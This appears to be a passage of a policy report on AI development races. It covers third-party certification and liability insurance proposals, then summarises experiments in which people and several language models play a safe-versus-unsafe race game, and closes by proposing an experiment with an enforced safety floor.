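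The problem of customers choosing their inspectors already arises in AI policy. AI Frontiers' 2026 essay *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticises American proposals under which developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers. Connecticut has passed a law creating a pilot with up to five such organisations.

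The essay proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, so that whoever assesses the risk also stands to lose money. This would give insurers a reason to be strict about accidents they could afford to pay for. It would do less about a catastrophe large enough to bankrupt the insurer, because an insurer, like a fined company, can't lose more than it has.

Competition between regulated companies doesn't always weaken standards. A study described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* found that firms under competitive pressure tended to spend more on safety and have lower injury rates, and concluded that competition deters corporate misconduct. But workplace injuries are common enough for employees and investors to notice, while a developer that secretly took less care in an AI race might leave no visible sign until it had won.

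## Do people and AI agents race as the models predict?

In the models, competitors either calculate their best choice or copy whoever earns more. Two experiments from 2026 tested how people and AI systems play a version of the race that Han and colleagues introduced in 2019. People took risks in more than half of their moves, but reacted to the level of danger much less than the theory predicts. The AI systems differed too much for any one to count as typical. No published experiment seems to have tested an enforced minimum safety level, with either few competitors or many.

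### A race for two pounds

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, describes an online experiment with people recruited through the platform Prolific. Of the 471 who signed up, 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules.

Each participant played a company in a race against one other participant. In every round, both chose a move at the same time. SAFE moved a player forward one step and UNSAFE one and a half. Two SAFE players earned 1 unit each per round and two UNSAFE players earned 2 each. If their moves differed, the UNSAFE player earned 2.4 and the SAFE player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and after each later one. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. Everyone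 who finished also received a fixed £2.

Only a player who won or tied for first place could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90% for a player who always chose UNSAFE, depending on the version of the game, and half that for a player who chose UNSAFE half the time. Losers kept their earnings from each round, however often they had chosen UNSAFE.

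If two players always choose SAFE, each can expect £1.18. If they always choose UNSAFE, each can expect £1.22 in the 10% version, 54p in the 60% version and 14p in the 90% version. So in the two riskier versions, each player can expect more money if both always choose SAFE than if both always choose UNSAFE.

### People hardly responded to the danger

The table compares people's choices with the predictions of an evolutionary model of the same game. The last column shows the setback risk for a winner who played UNSAFE as often as the average participant.

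| Highest possible setback risk | UNSAFE moves predicted | UNSAFE moves by people | Setback risk at the average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 64% | 6% |
| 60% | 98% | 56% | 33% |
| 90% | 2% | 56% | 51% |

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main hypotheses before collecting data, so that they could not choose hypotheses to fit the results. They expected people to be more careful in the 90% version than in the 60% version. They also expected people's attitudes to risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, to predict how they played. The data supported neither hypothesis.

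People chose UNSAFE more often in the 10% version than in the 60% version, and the difference is statistically significant in a simple test. However, that test treats the two players in a pair as independent, although they respond to each other. An analysis that allows for this, and for age, sex and nationality, shows no clear difference. The researchers also ran the 10% version months after the 60% version, with a different mix of people. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group.

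The evolutionary model fits these results better if players respond much less to earnings. In the best-fitting version, a player has only a 62% chance of copying a strategy that earns 50 units more, compared with 50% if the choice were random. This version reproduces the general pattern, but mostly because its players behave close to randomly.

If companies responded to danger as little as these participants did, high danger alone would not make them careful. The compliance zone, where evolutionary models predict that a floor is unnecessary, would be smaller than those models suggest. But participants had only a few pounds to lose, and a company that stood to lose everything might respond more strongly.

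### Does falling behind make people reckless?

The finding in the experiment's title comes from analyses the researchers didn't plan in advance. Exploratory results like this are weaker evidence, because anyone who makes enough comparisons will find some striking patterns by chance.

People's clearest tendency was to match their rivals. Among participants who had just played SAFE, the odds of an UNSAFE move were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just played UNSAFE. Some of this difference may reflect pairs that were reckless throughout. In the type of analysis the researchers preregistered, which accounts for differences between pairs, the odds ratio is only 1.3 and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

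The evidence about falling behind is weaker. After both players chose SAFE, the odds that a participant would play UNSAFE next rose by about a third for each step they were behind. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant (p = 0.113) when the analysis excludes each participant's first move. Among participants who had just played UNSAFE, the estimated effect is reversed, with those further ahead more likely to play UNSAFE again.

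A player's position is hard to interpret because UNSAFE moves put players ahead. A better test would place some players behind at random. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) varies the starting positions in a laboratory patent race, but it studies how much players invest in research, not how much care they take.

Even if trailing players do take more risks, fear may not be the reason. UNSAFE pays more in every round, and only a winner can suffer a setback, so a player who expects to lose need not worry about one. In the 90% version, a player can even expect to earn more by losing. Against a rival who always plays UNSAFE, a player who starts with SAFE and then copies the rival finishes half a step behind and can expect 33p, while one who ties by always choosing UNSAFE can expect 14p. A shared catastrophe, unlike this setback, would also harm the player who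 came second.

If people do respond to each other's moves, that casts doubt on the 2013 model's assumption that each team chooses its safety level once, without seeing its rivals' choices. If one company cuts corners on safety, others that had meant to be careful could then do the same. Extra risk-taking by players who are behind would support that model's private-information version, in which weaker teams take less care, and the account of a frustrated runner-up in the model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe. It would also be another reason for the minimum safety level to cover companies that are behind as well as the leader.

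However, neither pattern explains much of what people did. A statistical model in *Humans Are More Diverse*, by Phu-Hoa Pham and colleagues, predicts people's moves from the rival's last move, the gap between the players and three other facts about the race. Its accuracy, averaged over SAFE and UNSAFE moves, was 54%, barely better than guessing.

### When AI models play the same game

Pham and colleagues, who include Fernández Domingos and Han, also gave the game to seven large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Each model played 30 races against a copy of itself. In the first five rounds, the share of UNSAFE moves ranged from 17% for GPT-5 nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. The next table shows the share in each version of the game for five of the models. (The human figures leave out the first round.)

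| Version | People | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4 nano | GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 83.8% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| 60% | 55.8% | 80.1% | 72.3% | 70.8% | 49.6% | 15.1% |
| 90% | 56.4% | 69.9% | 53.9% | 62.6% | 56.7% | 14.5% |

The three Gemini models became more careful as the danger rose, as any of the theories would suggest. The two GPT models didn't.

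Claude Opus 5 changed its choices the most between versions. It nearly always chose UNSAFE in the 10% version and almost never in the 90% version, and its overall rate of 33% implies that it rarely did in the 60% version either. These choices maximize the two players' combined payoff, so this game would need no minimum safety level if every competitor played this way. But each copy of Claude Opus 5 faced a rival that behaved the same way, so the result doesn't show how it would respond to a reckless one.

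People varied much more than any single AI model. When Pham and colleagues sorted the players' moves and positions into eleven common patterns, people showed all eleven, while every Claude Opus 5 race fell into one of two. A simulated industry made up of copies of one AI model would therefore be unusually uniform, and could miss the danger from a single reckless competitor, who in Polborn's model determines the risk for everyone.

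It is also unclear how well the AI models understood the game. Pham and colleagues ran their main comprehension test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that is not one of the seven. This model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. When they changed the story around the game but kept the rules, its share of UNSAFE moves varied from 0% to about 33%.

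Instructions had an even larger effect. The researchers told some models to play an executive with one of six levels of willingness to take risks. Moving from the most cautious level to the boldest raised the share of UNSAFE moves by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. An AI agent's caution in such a race may therefore depend more on its instructions than on the incentives.

### What happened with more companies

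Of these experiments, only *Humans Are More Diverse* varies the number of competitors. GPT-5 nano and GPT-5.4 nano, two of OpenAI's smaller models, played in groups of three, four and five, with ten races for each combination of model, group size and risk level.

| Number of companies | UNSAFE moves, GPT-5 nano | UNSAFE moves, GPT-5.4 nano |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 26.8% | 87.0% |
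| 5 | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Neither model became steadily more reckless as companies joined. GPT-5.4 nano's rate was much lower with two companies, at about 55%, than with three. But the researchers didn't run the two-player races under matched conditions, and they warn against treating any of these differences as the effect of group size alone.

One reason is that the payoffs also change with the number of companies. As in the evolutionary race model, the companies split a fixed market, but each pays for its own precautions. If everyone plays SAFE, each company earns 1 unit per round in a two-company race, earns nothing in a four-company race and loses 0.2 units in a five-company race. The instructions also get longer as companies are added, which can affect a language model's choices.

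The evolutionary model of Han and colleagues predicts that extra competitors matter most when the risk is high. With a 90% risk, GPT-5 nano's share of UNSAFE moves rose from 13% with three companies to 29% with four, then fell to 24% with five. With a 10% risk, it changed less, from 17% with three companies to 21% with four and 20% with five. This roughly matches the prediction, but ten races per group is a small sample, and GPT-5.4 nano showed no such jump.

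GPT-5 nano also played UNSAFE more often when it was behind, in 33% of moves when it was last and 20% when it was in the lead. When the instructions described a bold executive, the pattern reversed, with 50% in last place and 63% in the lead. The researchers suggest this happened because reckless players had moved ahead. The same difficulty arises in the human experiment.

### Simulated regulators and role-playing games

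Other experiments include a regulator but no race. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues had two older language models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, play a developer, a regulator and a user. The payoffs match those in the earlier example from Alalawi and colleagues.

In theory, users can make regulators do their job by rejecting AI when the regulator has a bad reputation, provided that the cost of enforcement is low. In single-round games under this arrangement, GPT-4o users mostly trusted AI, developers mostly complied and regulators mostly enforced the rules, even when the cost was high. With Mistral Large, users mostly rejected AI, developers were mostly unsafe and regulators were mostly lenient, even when the cost was low. Over ten rounds, GPT-4o developers and regulators became less cooperative, while cooperation among Mistral Large developers and regulators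 dipped early and then recovered. The results depend too much on the choice of language model to show whether the arrangement would work. The experiment also has only one developer, so it doesn't test how developers behave in a race.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates six AI companies that divide their budgets between research, safety and products, and a regulator that can intervene after incidents. It mainly compares public and secret tests of AI systems, and doesn't vary the number of companies or set a minimum safety level.

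People have also acted out AI races in a role-playing game called Intelligence Rising, which a group of academics has run since 2019. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that the games support the fear that competition will lead to reckless use of unsafe technology. But *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) says that most players came by word of mouth from circles interested in AI strategy and AI risk. They may have expected a dangerous race and played accordingly. The games usually had 8 to 12 participants, often in teams of two or three, and didn't compare larger and smaller races under controlled conditions.

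### The missing experiment

None of these studies imposes a minimum safety level, so none can show whether such a minimum weakens the effect of extra competitors. Teesside University's description of the project behind the human experiment includes plans to test sanctions, rewards and safety agreements. The 2026 paper reports no such tests and lists monitoring, liability and a coordinated slowdown among its ideas for future work.

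The existing game would need only a few changes to test a safety floor. In the 60% version, a rule that allowed UNSAFE in at most half of the rounds would set a floor of 0.7. Researchers could randomly assign people to races of two or five, with or without this rule, and keep the payoffs for mutual care the same in both sizes. If the floor works as it does in the 2013 model, extra players should make people more reckless only up to the limit the rule sets.

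The researchers could run some races in which one player's setback wipes out everyone's earnings. This would add the shared harm that the present game lacks and show whether larger groups lose more often even when each player is just as careful. The researchers could also let players break the rule and inspect some of them at random. The enforcement models predict more cheating in races of five than in races of two, unless inspections become more frequent.
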